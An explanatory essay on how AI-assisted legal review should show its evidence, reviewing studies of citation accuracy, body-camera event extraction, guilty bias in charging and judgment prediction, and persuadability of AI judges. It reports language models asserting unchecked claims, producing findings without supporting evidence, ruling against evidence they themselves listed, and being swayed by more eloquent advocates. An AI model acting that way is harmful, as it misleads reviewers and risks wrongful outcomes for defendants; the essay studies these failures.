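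Chen and colleagues tested how the trace accompanying a recommendation affects its reviewer, but they used language models as the reviewers. Five models judged restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks, where the right choice had to meet several criteria at once. The evidence stayed the same while the trace varied from nothing to a step-by-step account. When a recommendation was wrong, the most elaborate trace included a false statement that the criterion the restaurant failed had been verified.

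The models still caught almost every error, partly because the contrary evidence was always in front of them. But some rejected more correct recommendations as the trace grew more detailed. The most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of them to rejecting 96%, while the two Anthropic models in the test barely changed. Lawyers may react differently, so the experiment mainly shows that a trace can change decisions without adding any evidence.

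In half of the study's conditions, the restaurant reviews given to the models did not identify the restaurant. About 60% of the wrongful rejections in those conditions cited this problem. After the researchers added the restaurant's name to each review, the models stopped giving that reason, although some wrongful rejections remained. A debt file can contain statements for two credit cards, so an evidence trail should identify the account as well as the page.

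Procedural information is more useful when the software records it as it works. If the log shows that the software never opened page 31, the developers need to improve the search. If the software opened the page but did not use the date, the fault is in a later step. In either case, the reviewer still has to read page 31 to find out when the man last paid.

### Writing the finding last

Some systems write an answer first and then look for sources that seem to support it. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, proposed the opposite order, in which the software chooses its evidence before it writes anything. The Los Angeles assistant uses a version of this method:

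1. **Retrieve pages.** The software converts the scanned file into text and selects the pages that seem most relevant to one part of a requirement.
2. **Extract quotations.** A language model copies out the sentences and tables needed to decide the point.
3. **Match them to the file.** A conventional program searches the original file for each quotation. It ignores differences in spacing and tolerates small errors in copying, then replaces the model's version with the exact words in the file.
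4. **Discard what it can't find.** A quotation with no match goes no further.
5. **Write the finding.** The language model receives only the surviving quotations and tables. It writes "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" with a short explanation that cites them.

The matching step does not depend on the language model being reliable. If the model invents a sentence about a payment in 2021, the search for that sentence should fail, and it can't be used to support the finding. Slobodkin and colleagues also found that their method made citations much shorter, which cut the effort of fact-checking by more than half.

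Telling a model to stick to the evidence is a weaker safeguard. *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (2026) examined six reports on the contents of two phones, written by three language models that were told to use only the evidence. Of the reports' 612 separate claims, 163 had no support and four contradicted the evidence. For one phone, human reviewers had decided that the evidence allowed no reportable facts, but the models produced findings anyway. Two phones are too few to give a general error rate, but the results are a good reason to check each claim individually.

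Attributing first can't correct a bad search. If the software fails to retrieve page 31, it will write a finding that matches the complaint's sentence exactly but is wrong. One remedy is to search separately for passages that conflict with the alleged date, because a search for support will tend to favour the complaint.

A model can find both passages and still reach a poor conclusion. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), language models acting as judges listed the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. The study examined cases where a model chose one side although the evidence was mixed and the rules allowed it to choose neither. In most of these cases, the model's own list included the evidence it ruled against. Two of the models did this less often, in 27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37. The written finding should therefore explain why it prefers one passage to the other. In the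 debt case, "the sworn statement outweighs the unsworn allegation" would give a reviewer enough to agree or disagree with.

### Precision, coverage and genuine quotations

Two measures describe how well citations support a text. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, define a citation as precise if the source supports at least one claim in the sentence it accompanies. A sentence is covered if its citations together support every claim in it. Over a whole report:

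citation precision = precise citations ÷ all citations

citation coverage = covered sentences ÷ all sentences that need a citation

The sentence "The defendant last paid on 4 December 2021, and the company sued within four years" might have one citation, to the complaint's allegation. The citation supports the first half, so precision is 100%, but nothing supports the date of the lawsuit, so coverage is zero. Adding the court's filing stamp as a second citation brings both measures to 100%. The claim is still out of time, but the measures don't show this because they don't count the statement that nobody cited.

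An evidence trail should show the reviewer the words in the file and keep the software's own wording separate. Worledge and colleagues had people check answers from several systems. The checkers took over 40% longer on a sentence that paraphrased its source than on one that quoted it directly, and up to three times as long on some looser texts. When a system selected its quotations first, 95% to 100% of its citations were precise. The systems date from 2024, but comparing a quotation with its source is probably still easier than judging a paraphrase.

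Newer models copy text accurately but often quote too little of it to fully support their claims. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked fourteen models 222 medical questions and told them to support every claim with an exact quotation from clinical guidelines. Claude Opus 5 supplied real quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but they fully supported only 37.1%. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%. Another language model judged the support, and the researchers validated its judgments against human ones.

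Most of the missing support was in the guidelines. When the researchers searched the same sections again for better quotations, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. A legal system could do the same by sending each unsupported part of a finding back for another search, and flagging it if the search fails. The percentages may not carry over to court files, which are messier than guidelines and contain documents from people who disagree.

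A quotation can also mislead when it is taken out of context. One system in the 2024 study produced the claim that property is "not a Fundamental Right" in India and quoted a web page word for word, but the quoted words were one of the possible answers to a multiple-choice question. Worledge and colleagues found only three bad citations among 1,383 from the system that answered in direct quotations, and all three were quotations taken out of context. The risk is probably higher in a criminal file, because when an officer reads an accusation aloud in an interview and the suspect denies it, the transcript still contains the accusation in full.

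*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) classifies errors in citations to earlier cases, including a page number that doesn't support the point, a quotation with a word or two changed, and a real case that doesn't support the proposition at all. In one example, the court wrote that certain rules "cannot support a claim" of a particular kind, and the altered version reverses the meaning. Exact matching would catch this change in a quotation, but it wouldn't catch an incorrect summary of the case in the software's own words.

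An evidence trail that marks a citation as "verified" should specify what the software verified, since finding the cited words in a document is much easier than deciding whether they support the point. Even people don't always agree on whether a page supports a legal proposition. For *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), researchers deliberately corrupted citations in American court opinions and briefs, and human annotators agreed in 84–88% of cases that the new citation no longer supported the text. In some of the remaining cases, the new citation may have supported the text by chance.

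### Timestamps as evidence

For a recording, the equivalent of a page reference is a start and end time. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) tested systems that turn police body-camera footage into a list of events, such as a search or the use of a Taser, each with its own start and end time. Four of the systems also produced a transcript that labelled every speaker as an officer, a member of the public or someone else.

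The researchers used 27 publicly released British recordings, 118 minutes in all. Between 13.6% and 29.5% of the events that the systems reported lacked adequate support in the footage. The systems also failed to attribute between 27.7% and 47.6% of the utterances to the right kind of speaker. The best transcript had a word error rate of only 5.7%, so a reviewer could easily trust it and miss that it assigns a bystander's threat to the suspect.

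Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. The count of unsupported events includes duplicates, uncertain events and events that the footage partly supported. An utterance that a system missed altogether counts as a failed attribution. A language model judged whether the footage supported each event. It agreed with human annotators on 96 of 100 events, but accepted as supported one of the 25 that the humans had found unsupported. Because that sample is so small, the model's true error rate on unsupported events could be close to one in five.

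The recordings also over-represent serious and high-profile incidents, because news outlets had published 24 of the 27. No police force has used the systems that describe events. The study suggests that reviewers would have to check every event they rely on, but it is not a reliable estimate of how often software would fail in routine police work.

The interval is very useful for that check. California's law requires police to identify the footage behind an AI report but not the moment in it that supports each sentence, and a defence lawyer with a 45-minute recording needs to know that moment. Mustafa and Husain add that someone contesting a claim must also know that AI generated it, which version did so, what it originally produced and how often it errs on similar recordings. Noise matters a lot to that error rate, because all four systems did worst on recordings dominated by shouting or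 crowds.

A timestamp that links a claim to a recording can make it look as if somebody has already checked the claim, even when it is wrong. The timestamp also can't lead the reviewer to a moment that the software overlooked, such as a suspect raising his hands. Even when an event is well supported, the evidence establishes only that it matches the recording, which shows the encounter from the officer's position.

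### When can a log prove a legal finding?

In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) proposes a test for whether a log can answer a yes-or-no question about a particular event, such as whether protected data left an organisation. Under this test, the log must connect the recorded events to the relevant legal category, a connection Janssen calls typing. It must also record the relation on which the answer depends, such as where information came from or whether someone's authority was still valid at the time.

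Suppose the log in the debt case reads "opened pages 2 and 31, extracted two dates, result: satisfied". It doesn't identify either date as a last payment or relate the dates to the day the company sued. An auditor could tell that the software ran, but not whether the claim was in time. Protecting the log against tampering wouldn't help, because it never contained the necessary facts.

The test is also useful for judging the human review. One of Janssen's examples is whether a person was able to intervene. A record that an official approved a refusal at 14:03 doesn't show this. The log would also have to show that she had the authority to reject the refusal and enough time to do so before the letter went out. For the same reason, a list of approvals wouldn't have won Uber its case in Amsterdam.

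The test is useful in practice because an office can apply it before buying a system, by listing the questions a court might ask and checking what the log would need to record. It may seem close to a truism, since nobody can answer a question from a record that lacks the relevant facts. Janssen accepts that the test would be trivial if the logs in use already contained these facts.

Janssen presents the two conditions as necessary but not sufficient. A log can still wrongly label an allegation as sworn evidence. The test excludes evaluative questions, such as whether a system is fair. It would also be hard to apply to some legal requirements, such as whether a person *reasonably* feared injury, because people can agree on every event but disagree about the answer.

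Janssen has planned an experiment but reported no results in the July 2026 version. Three groups of experts would answer the same questions, one using a plain log, one using a log that also shows where information came from, and one using a record that meets both conditions. If the experts with the plain log did just as well on questions about relations between events, the proposal would fail by Janssen's own standard.

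### Why this charge and not another?

A prosecutor often has several lawful charges to choose from, and a record of the steps in a case doesn't explain the choice. *How to Keep AI From Destroying Prosecution*, a New Atlantis article co-written by a former trial attorney, describes a 2021 case in Albuquerque, New Mexico, in which someone in a car fired shots during an encounter with a sheriff's deputy. Prosecutors charged the suspect with aggravated assault on a peace officer, although they could legally have charged attempted murder.

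The workflow is easy to record. Police filed a complaint, a judge found probable cause, a grand jury returned an indictment, and the prosecutor added or dropped charges as evidence came in. The reasons for charging assault rather than attempted murder were more complicated. Attempted murder requires proof of intent to kill, and New Mexico courts don't presume that intent from the firing of a gun. The dashboard camera recorded the sound of shots but didn't show the suspect, and no bullet hit the deputy's car. The defence could have argued that he fired warning shots, or that the noises were fireworks. The assault charge avoided the need to prove intent to kill and carried a comparable sentence.

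None of this reasoning appeared in the complaint or the indictment. A good evidence trail would preserve much of the material behind it, including the audio and the lack of damage to the car. It would not contain the prosecutor's prediction of what a jury would believe, because that prediction isn't in the file.

A system that uses a language model can leave an audit trail by matching its quotations to the file and storing the result, so The New Atlantis goes too far in claiming that language models leave none. Software that always gives the same output for the same facts and rules, which the magazine also calls for, would make decisions easier to reproduce, but it would also repeat its mistakes. An office can already examine what happened if it keeps the original output and the system version.

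The magazine is right, though, that the trail for a charging decision has a gap. It needs one more entry, in which the prosecutor lists the serious alternatives and explains why they were rejected. The prosecutor has to write this entry, because reasons that software produces after someone has picked the charge are only another procedural trace. American prosecutors generally don't have to disclose this kind of internal reasoning to the defence, so the entry would mostly help a supervisor who reviews the charge, or a colleague who takes over the case.

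## Why do automated legal analyses miss exculpatory material?

American prosecutors can usually keep their reasons for a charge private, but they must hand over evidence that helps the accused. The rule comes from *Brady v. Maryland*, a 1963 US Supreme Court case. John Brady admitted taking part in a robbery and murder but said his companion did the killing. Prosecutors withheld a statement in which the companion admitted the killing, even though Brady's lawyer had asked for the companion's statements. Brady was sentenced to death. The Court held that withholding favourable evidence violates due process if the evidence is material to guilt or punishment, whether or not the prosecutor acted in good faith.

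Evidence is "material" if there is a reasonable probability that disclosure would have changed the result. The defence has to show only that the failure to disclose undermines confidence in the outcome, not that disclosure would more likely than not have led to an acquittal. In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), the Court added that judges must weigh all the withheld items together, and that prosecutors have a duty to learn of favourable evidence the police hold.

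English law imposes duties earlier, during the investigation. Under the code of practice to the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996, investigators must pursue all reasonable lines of inquiry, whether these point towards or away from the suspect. They must also record negative information that may be relevant, such as the fact that several people at the scene noticed nothing unusual. Prosecutors must then disclose whatever might reasonably undermine their case or assist the defence, a lower threshold for disclosure than Brady's.

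### What a filter leaves out

Suppose the police copy 30,000 messages from a robbery suspect's phone, and a program shows the prosecutor the 150 that seem most relevant to the robbery. Twenty minutes before the robbery, the suspect wrote "still at mum's, her boiler's broken". His mother lives across town. The message doesn't mention a robbery, so the program ranks it far down the list. The prosecutor reads only the 150 suspicious messages, so she doesn't know about the alibi and can't disclose it.

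If a prosecutor failed to disclose an exculpatory message because a program ranked it low, the ranking would be a poor excuse under Brady, since good faith is irrelevant and the police had the message all along. Materiality also depends on the combined effect of the undisclosed evidence. A program that scores each item separately might discard a witness's uncertainty about the robber's height, a blurred photograph and a bus ticket, although together they could change the verdict.

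The prosecutor could give the defence everything on the phone. That would address much of the disclosure problem, but the defence would then have to do the search, and in places like Colorado it already gets the evidence last and has less time to review it.

A program can also receive the exculpatory material and still conclude that the suspect is guilty. Researchers have measured this failure in several experiments and have some idea of what causes it.

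### Sources of the lean towards guilt

Researchers in legal judgment prediction train models to predict charges, verdicts and sentences from a description of the facts. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, point out that these descriptions usually set out the prosecution's version. Models receive this version even for cases that ended in acquittal, and treat it as neutral fact.

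The cases are also a skewed sample, because prosecutors drop many weak ones before trial. *The Cases LJP Never Sees* (Lu, Wei et al., 2026) cites an acquittal rate below 0.1% since 2010 in cases brought by Chinese public prosecutors. A model that always answered "guilty" would be right in more than 99.9% of them.

General chatbots learn from much more than court records, but Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, suspect a similar imbalance in their training data. Police reports, press releases and the news stories based on them seem to outnumber anything defence lawyers publish. Charging documents state that the defendant "unlawfully" and "knowingly" did something that nobody has yet proven. More than 90% of American convictions also come from guilty pleas, which leave little record of a defence. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from what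 is publicly available and didn't examine the training data.

Users' instructions can make a program more likely to miss exculpatory material. If a prosecutor asks it to "identify the charges this report supports", the natural answer is a list of charges. Asking it to find the legal requirement with the weakest evidence would direct it to look for weaknesses in the case instead.

### 144,000 memos about 20 arrests

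Pulvino and colleagues expected to find racial bias when they asked ChatGPT to write charging memos. They randomly chose 20 real police reports on shoplifting and drug offences from Buffalo, Seattle and Oklahoma City, and wrote a second version of each that contained a legal flaw. Eight of the flaws were minor, four cast some doubt on the evidence, and eight were critical, such as a serious violation of the suspect's constitutional rights.

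Each version appeared with 30 suspect names, half of them typical of Black men and half of White men. The researchers used four prompts, one short and one detailed from both a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. They ran every combination 30 times, producing about 144,000 memos (20 × 2 × 30 × 4 × 30). Each memo came with a score for how strongly the model favoured filing charges.

Race made no significant difference, but the model systematically recommended prosecution, even when the evidence was minimal, the police had clearly violated the constitution or the request came from a defence lawyer.

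The experiment is smaller than the number of memos suggests, since they all describe the same 20 incidents. Recommending prosecution may also have been correct for many of the original reports and for those with only a minor flaw, so the eight reports with critical flaws are the main test of whether exculpatory material was missed.

The prompts may also explain part of the result. The detailed prosecutor's prompt offered two choices: file charges, or send the suspect to a diversion program and dismiss the case. It had no separate option to reject a case outright, which an illegal search might call for, although its scoring instructions did mention weak evidence and legal barriers. The defence prompts asked what the prosecutor would probably do, as well as how to defend the case. A prediction that the prosecutor will file charges can be accurate, and it doesn't show that the model would argue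 badly for the defence.

The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now very old. Pulvino and colleagues argue that newer models will have their own biases, which could be harder to notice. That is reasonable, but a prosecutor's office can't determine from it how biased a current model is.

### Cases that prosecutors dropped

Lu and colleagues tested newer models on cases in which prosecutors had to decide whether to go to court at all. Their test set, PDP-Bench, contains 4,630 decisions published by Chinese prosecutors, dated from January 2014 to March 2026 and covering 190 charges. Besides prosecuting, the prosecutors could decline a case in three ways:

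- **Insufficient evidence:** the evidence doesn't meet the standard for conviction.
- **Statutory non-prosecution:** the conduct isn't a crime, or the law excludes liability, for example because of self-defence.
- **Discretionary non-prosecution:** the suspect committed a crime, but the prosecutor waives punishment.

Seven models read the facts, the suspect's details and the procedural history, then chose one of the four outcomes. The study scores each outcome with F1, which combines precision and recall. For insufficient evidence, precision is the share of the model's "insufficient evidence" answers that match the prosecutors' decisions, and recall is the share of the prosecutors' "insufficient evidence" decisions that the model identifies.

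F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect model would score 1.

| Model | Prosecution | Insufficient evidence | Statutory | Discretionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
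| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

Every model did much better on prosecutions than on statutory and discretionary non-prosecutions. GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that an office could run on its own computers, scored 0.91 on prosecutions but almost never got "insufficient evidence" cases right. An office that looked only at the prosecution score would badly overestimate the model.

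Part of the gap arises because F1 depends on how common an outcome is. A hypothetical program might recognise 80% of the cases prosecutors dropped and wrongly drop 10% of the cases they pursued. Its F1 for dropped cases would be 0.84 if prosecutors dropped half of all cases, but 0.59 if they dropped one in ten, even with the same error rates. Most of the scores rose on a balanced set of 100 cases, 25 for each outcome. Gemini's score for statutory non-prosecution went from 0.56 to about 0.84.

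Lu and colleagues prefer the unbalanced set because they want the proportions a real office would see. But they say that Chinese authorities publish far fewer non-prosecution decisions than prosecutions. A real office may therefore decline to prosecute a larger share of its cases than the benchmark suggests, and the models might score better there.

F1 also doesn't show which way a model errs. A low score for insufficient evidence could come from overlooking weak cases or from calling strong ones weak. The models that were best at predicting charges in a separate test tended to miss more of the real prosecutions (a correlation of −0.62), which hints that both happen. Seven models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result doesn't fit the idea that every model is consistently biased toward prosecution.

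In one case, a livestock official helped his nephew get a 100,000-yuan subsidy by certifying a sheep farm that didn't qualify. Prosecutors dropped the embezzlement case because they couldn't prove that the official meant to take the money. He denied it and had never held the funds, and the only direct evidence on a related bribery claim was one statement from the alleged briber. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the same evidence but treated the official's help with the application as proof of intent. It gave the exculpatory material too little weight, as did the models in *Cherry-pick Override* that ruled against evidence they had listed themselves.

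In another case, a village officer had falsified compensation records worth 47,550 yuan. Gemini applied the corruption law for state officials, which has a threshold of 30,000 yuan. The prosecutors decided his work didn't make him a state official. The law that applied to him had a threshold of 60,000 yuan, so his conduct wasn't a crime. A reviewer could catch this mistake if the evidence trail named the law Gemini had applied.

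The discretionary cases are harder to judge. One driver caused a fatal accident, turned himself in, compensated the family and obtained their forgiveness. Gemini treated these facts as reasons for a lighter sentence, while the prosecutors treated them as reasons not to prosecute. Another prosecutor might have made the same choice as Gemini, so a low score in this column partly reflects disagreement about how lenient to be.

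The facts in PDP-Bench come from prosecutors' finished decisions, and legal experts made small additions where these were too brief to support the outcome. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether a model can find exculpatory material in a disorderly file. A raw police file is likely to be harder for a model.

The researchers also tried to fix the problem by training a small model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding it for each correct answer and giving it more examples of dropped cases. When insufficient-evidence cases made up 55% of the training set, the model identified 91% of such cases in the benchmark, up from 24%. But only 8% of its "insufficient evidence" answers were correct, down from 64%. The model gave that answer more often without getting better at identifying the cases where it applied.

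### Adding a defence lawyer

Jeong and Lee tried to correct the lean while the model works on a case, without retraining it. In their system, OBJECTION, a single language model plays both the judge and a defence lawyer. It works through the three stages of criminal liability used in civil law countries such as Germany and South Korea:

1. **Offence.** Did the defendant's conduct and state of mind meet every element of the crime?
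2. **Unlawfulness.** Did something justify the conduct, such as self-defence?
3. **Culpability.** Can the court hold the defendant personally responsible, or was he, for example, insane?

At each stage, the judge drafts a finding, the lawyer argues against it, and the judge decides again with both texts to hand. If J is the model instructed as a judge and L the same model instructed as a lawyer, then:

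draft = J(facts)

defence = L(draft, facts)

finding = J(draft, defence, facts)

The lawyer must quote the facts and may answer "No Objection". The judge should accept only the points that fit the facts. If the revised finding favours the defendant, the program records an acquittal and skips the remaining stages.

One Korean case shows how this can change a result. After a quarrel over gambling, a 76-year-old man returned to the defendant's home with a knife, threatened to kill him, and cut him. After someone took the knife away, the defendant held the man down with a knee on his neck for about 10 minutes and called the police twice. The man died. The judge's draft rejected self-defence on the grounds that the danger had passed once the knife was gone. The lawyer replied that the man was still struggling and making threats, and that the defendant had held him only until the police came. The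 judge changed its finding to justified.

The lawyer identified important facts that the draft had underrated, but also argued that the defendant had "no other means" of restraining the man. The revised finding accepted that the defendant had no reasonable alternative. Yet somebody else in the room had taken the knife, so another person may have been able to help. A human reviewer should be as sceptical of the defence argument as of the draft.

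### Fewer wrongful convictions, more wrongful acquittals

Jeong and Lee tested OBJECTION on 3,412 real judgments from South Korean trial courts, 2,121 of them acquittals. Their main measure is the false guilty rate, the share of acquitted defendants whom the program finds guilty. With Qwen-2.5-7B as the model, the rate was 16.69% for OBJECTION. It was 82.93% for LJPIV, a competing method for which they fine-tuned a version of the same model.

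That comparison makes OBJECTION look better than it should, because LJPIV is a very weak baseline. LJPIV learned from Chinese cases, including acquittals that researchers had invented by rewriting convictions. On the Korean judgments, it also acquitted half of the guilty defendants, so it convicted innocent defendants at a higher rate than guilty ones.

A fairer comparison uses the same model with and without the lawyer. In the table below, the version without the lawyer still follows the three stages.

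| Model | Innocent found guilty, without → with lawyer | Guilty acquitted, without → with lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84.49% → 16.69% | 9.99% → 31.29% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.19% → 29.89% | 1.16% → 36.10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.73% → 46.39% | 45.08% → 19.05% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.75% → 61.95% | not given |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 59.71% → 58.46% | not given |

For Qwen, the defence lawyer prevented about 1,440 wrongful guilty findings and caused about 275 wrongful acquittals, which is an improvement even if the two errors are equally bad. For Llama, however, the defence lawyer led to more wrongful guilty findings, and GPT-4.1 mini's findings hardly changed.

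The first three models are small and date from 2024, and even the two commercial ones are well behind those in PDP-Bench. A current model might need the lawyer less or resist its weak arguments better, but the study can't show which.

The drawback of adding the lawyer was clearer in Jeong and Lee's first experiment, which used Chinese cases with invented acquittals. The false guilty rate fell from 53.21% to 10.71%, but the share of guilty defendants whom the program acquitted rose from 3.93% to 33.93%. LJPIV, whose training data resembled these cases, did better than the program with the lawyer on both measures, with a false guilty rate of 9.29% and 27.14% of guilty defendants acquitted.

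Jeong and Lee defend the trade-off by arguing that a false conviction is irreversible while a false acquittal can be corrected. Whether a false acquittal can be corrected depends on where the program is used. In the United States, prosecutors generally can't try someone again after an acquittal, but an office that uses the program only to flag doubtful files can reread the file.

### A counterweight or better reasoning?

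According to the study, the lawyer acts as a counterweight and doesn't improve the model's reasoning. The lawyer moves the decision boundary, which is how strong the case for guilt must seem before the program finds someone guilty. Better reasoning would reduce both wrong guilty findings and wrong not-guilty findings, but moving the boundary usually reduces one and increases the other.

Results from a second set of Chinese cases support this. When the researchers removed the lawyer from the full system, the false guilty rate rose from 23.20% to 38.80%, but wrongful acquittals fell from 21.60% to 2.00%. So the lawyer had changed slightly more findings about guilty defendants than about innocent ones. When they replaced the lawyer with a neutral critic that checks the reasoning without taking a side, the system found 56.40% of innocent defendants guilty. When they added the lawyer to LJPIV,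 which was already trained to look for innocence, the combined system acquitted 99.60% of guilty defendants.

Moving the boundary between guilty and not guilty verdicts can still be worthwhile. Qwen without the lawyer found 84% of acquitted Korean defendants guilty, so its boundary was badly placed. But an office can't know where its own program's boundary is unless it tests the program on cases with guilty defendants and cases with innocent ones. A program that acquits everyone would look perfect in a demonstration with only innocent defendants.

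The wrongful acquittals also show why a reviewer should read the reasons. Qwen made 404 of them on the Korean judgments, 370 at the offence stage. In roughly 68% of those 370, the elements of the crime were met according to the written reasoning but not according to the final label, a contradiction that anyone comparing the two would notice. The same error could also have produced some correct acquittals by luck, in which case the 16.69% would overstate the quality of Qwen's reasoning.

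### AI judges and the stronger advocate

A defence argument may change a model's finding because it draws attention to an important fact, or because it is well written. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measured how much the choice of advocate matters. The study used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Four language models wrote 1,200 arguments in total, covering both sides of each case. Then 20 model set-ups, some using the same model with different amounts of reasoning, judged the cases after reading one argument per side.

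The researchers assigned the advocates to the sides at random. If the judges ignored the quality of the arguments, each advocate should therefore win about half the time. For two advocates, the study measures the difference like this:

persuadability = |wins of A − wins of B| ÷ (2 × number of trials)

An advocate that wins 75 of 100 trials gives a score of 0.25, because it won 25 percentage points more than an even split.

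Every judge could be persuaded to some extent. The stronger advocate typically won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and more than 90% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were harder to sway than the DeepSeek and larger Qwen models.

The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026) quoted the finding that every model was "measurably persuadable". Some persuadability is appropriate, because judges are supposed to respond to arguments. The cases have no agreed right answer, so the experiment can't show how often persuasion led to a mistake. A low persuadability score isn't always good, since a judge that can't tell strong arguments from weak ones might choose almost at random.

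Some evidence suggests that the advocates' wording mattered as well as their points. In half of the set-ups, the advocates received a summary of the arguments from the real case. If weaker advocates had merely overlooked good points, the summary should have helped them catch up. But the average persuadability of the Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.1 judges hardly differed with or without it.

The experiment used disputed questions of law, so its percentages don't apply to findings about evidence. It still suggests a risk for systems like OBJECTION. If the supplier replaced the lawyer model with a more eloquent one, the program might acquit more people even though their files hadn't changed. An office would need to repeat its tests on both innocent and guilty defendants after every such update.

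It might be safer for the software lawyer to give the human reviewer its objections and the passages it relies on, and leave the decision to the reviewer. Researchers have directly tested whether people decide better when they see both sides. The software would also have to search the whole file. In the robbery case, the message about the boiler was not among the 150 selected, so a software lawyer that received only those would miss it.

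## Does showing evidence for both sides help the reviewer?

Software could show a reviewer both sides of a case with little extra work, for example by passing on the objections of OBJECTION's defence lawyer. Experiments on people give mixed evidence on whether this helps, and they suggest that how the evidence is laid out can also matter.

### Four layouts

Suppose the file on the robbery suspect contains three items. A shop assistant picked him out of a line-up, police found a jacket like the robber's in his flat, and his message about the boiler puts him at his mother's house 20 minutes before the robbery.

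The simplest layout has two columns, with the line-up and the jacket in one and the message in the other. It is quick to read, but it doesn't show how each item fits a rival explanation. If thousands of people own the same jacket, the match is only weak evidence of who robbed the shop.

A matrix adds the rival explanations. The best-known version is used in the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer designed for intelligence analysts. As Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, the analyst puts the explanations in columns and the evidence in rows, then marks each item as consistent or inconsistent with each explanation, taking the item's credibility into account. The explanation with the fewest inconsistent items counts as the most likely.

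| | The suspect robbed the shop | Someone else robbed it |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant picks him out | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Similar jacket in his flat | Consistent | Consistent, if the jacket is common |
| Message from his mother's house | Inconsistent | Consistent |

A simple count produces a tie here, so the reviewer has to ask how reliable the line-up was and whether the suspect sent the message to give himself an alibi. Critics of ACH also point out that its final ranking leaves out supporting evidence, and that working row by row hides connections between items. For example, if the assistant recognised the jacket and not the face, the first two rows are one piece of evidence.

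An argument graph shows such connections. *Tunnel Vision in Decisions on Guilt* (Maegherman, 2023) traces it back to the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore, who treated proof as a chain of propositions, each supporting the next. The message supports the claim that the suspect was at his mother's house, which supports the claim that he could not have reached the shop. A prosecutor can attack either link, for instance by showing that the drive takes only 15 minutes. But a graph of a whole case file soon becomes too complex to use.

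All three layouts can accompany a recommendation. The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed leaving the recommendation out, an approach he calls "evaluative AI", in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). With this approach, the prosecutor might suggest that the suspect's brother had borrowed the jacket, and the software would list the evidence for and against that explanation without choosing an answer. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for skin cancer, which shows the evidence in an image for and against each possible diagnosis.

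Weighing evidence for both sides takes more effort than reading a recommendation, and some users may prefer the recommendation, as *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) acknowledges. Miller himself accepts that recommendations may work best for decisions made at scale. A court with thousands of routine debt claims could reasonably use them, while a prosecutor deciding on a serious charge has more reason to spend the extra time.

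### What one missing item can do

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an item of evidence favours one explanation over another:

likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the suspect is guilty ÷ probability of the evidence if he is innocent

A ratio above 1 is incriminating and a ratio below 1 is exculpatory. Suppose the line-up has a ratio of 10, the jacket 4 and the message 1/20, so that an innocent man would be 20 times as likely as the robber to have sent it. If the items are independent, the reviewer can multiply them:

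odds of guilt = prior odds × ratio of each item

If the prior odds of guilt are even, the line-up and the jacket raise them to 1 × 10 × 4 = 40 to 1, a probability of 40/41, or about 98%. Adding the message lowers the odds to 40 × 1/20 = 2 to 1, a probability of 2/3, or about 67%. A prosecutor who never sees the message could feel almost certain of guilt, even though all the evidence they saw was accurate.

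The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If the assistant recognised only the jacket, the jacket adds no evidence beyond the line-up, and the probability with the message is 33%. The prior odds matter even more. If the suspect was initially one of 100 equally likely men, the prior odds are 1 to 99, and the probability is 29% without the message and 2% with it.

### Why courts resist the numbers

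In *R v Adams* (1996), an English rape case, DNA evidence pointed strongly to Denis Adams. But the victim had not picked him out at an identity parade, and his girlfriend gave him an alibi. A defence expert showed the jury how to put a number on each piece of evidence and combine the numbers. The Court of Appeal disapproved because it thought the method would draw jurors into needless complexity when they should use their common sense, and that jurors might choose very different numbers for the same witness.

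A judge who accepted the method would still need a prior probability and a threshold for convicting. The Dutch legal scholar Anne Ruth Mackor has presented a model that fixes neither, and *Bayesian decision theory can guide legal factfinding* objects that such a model gives a judge no way to decide. The article proposes choosing the verdict with the best expected outcome. For example, if convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a judge should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, about 91%. The judge would then convict the robbery suspect at 98% but not at 67%. However, nobody can measure how much worse one error is than the other.

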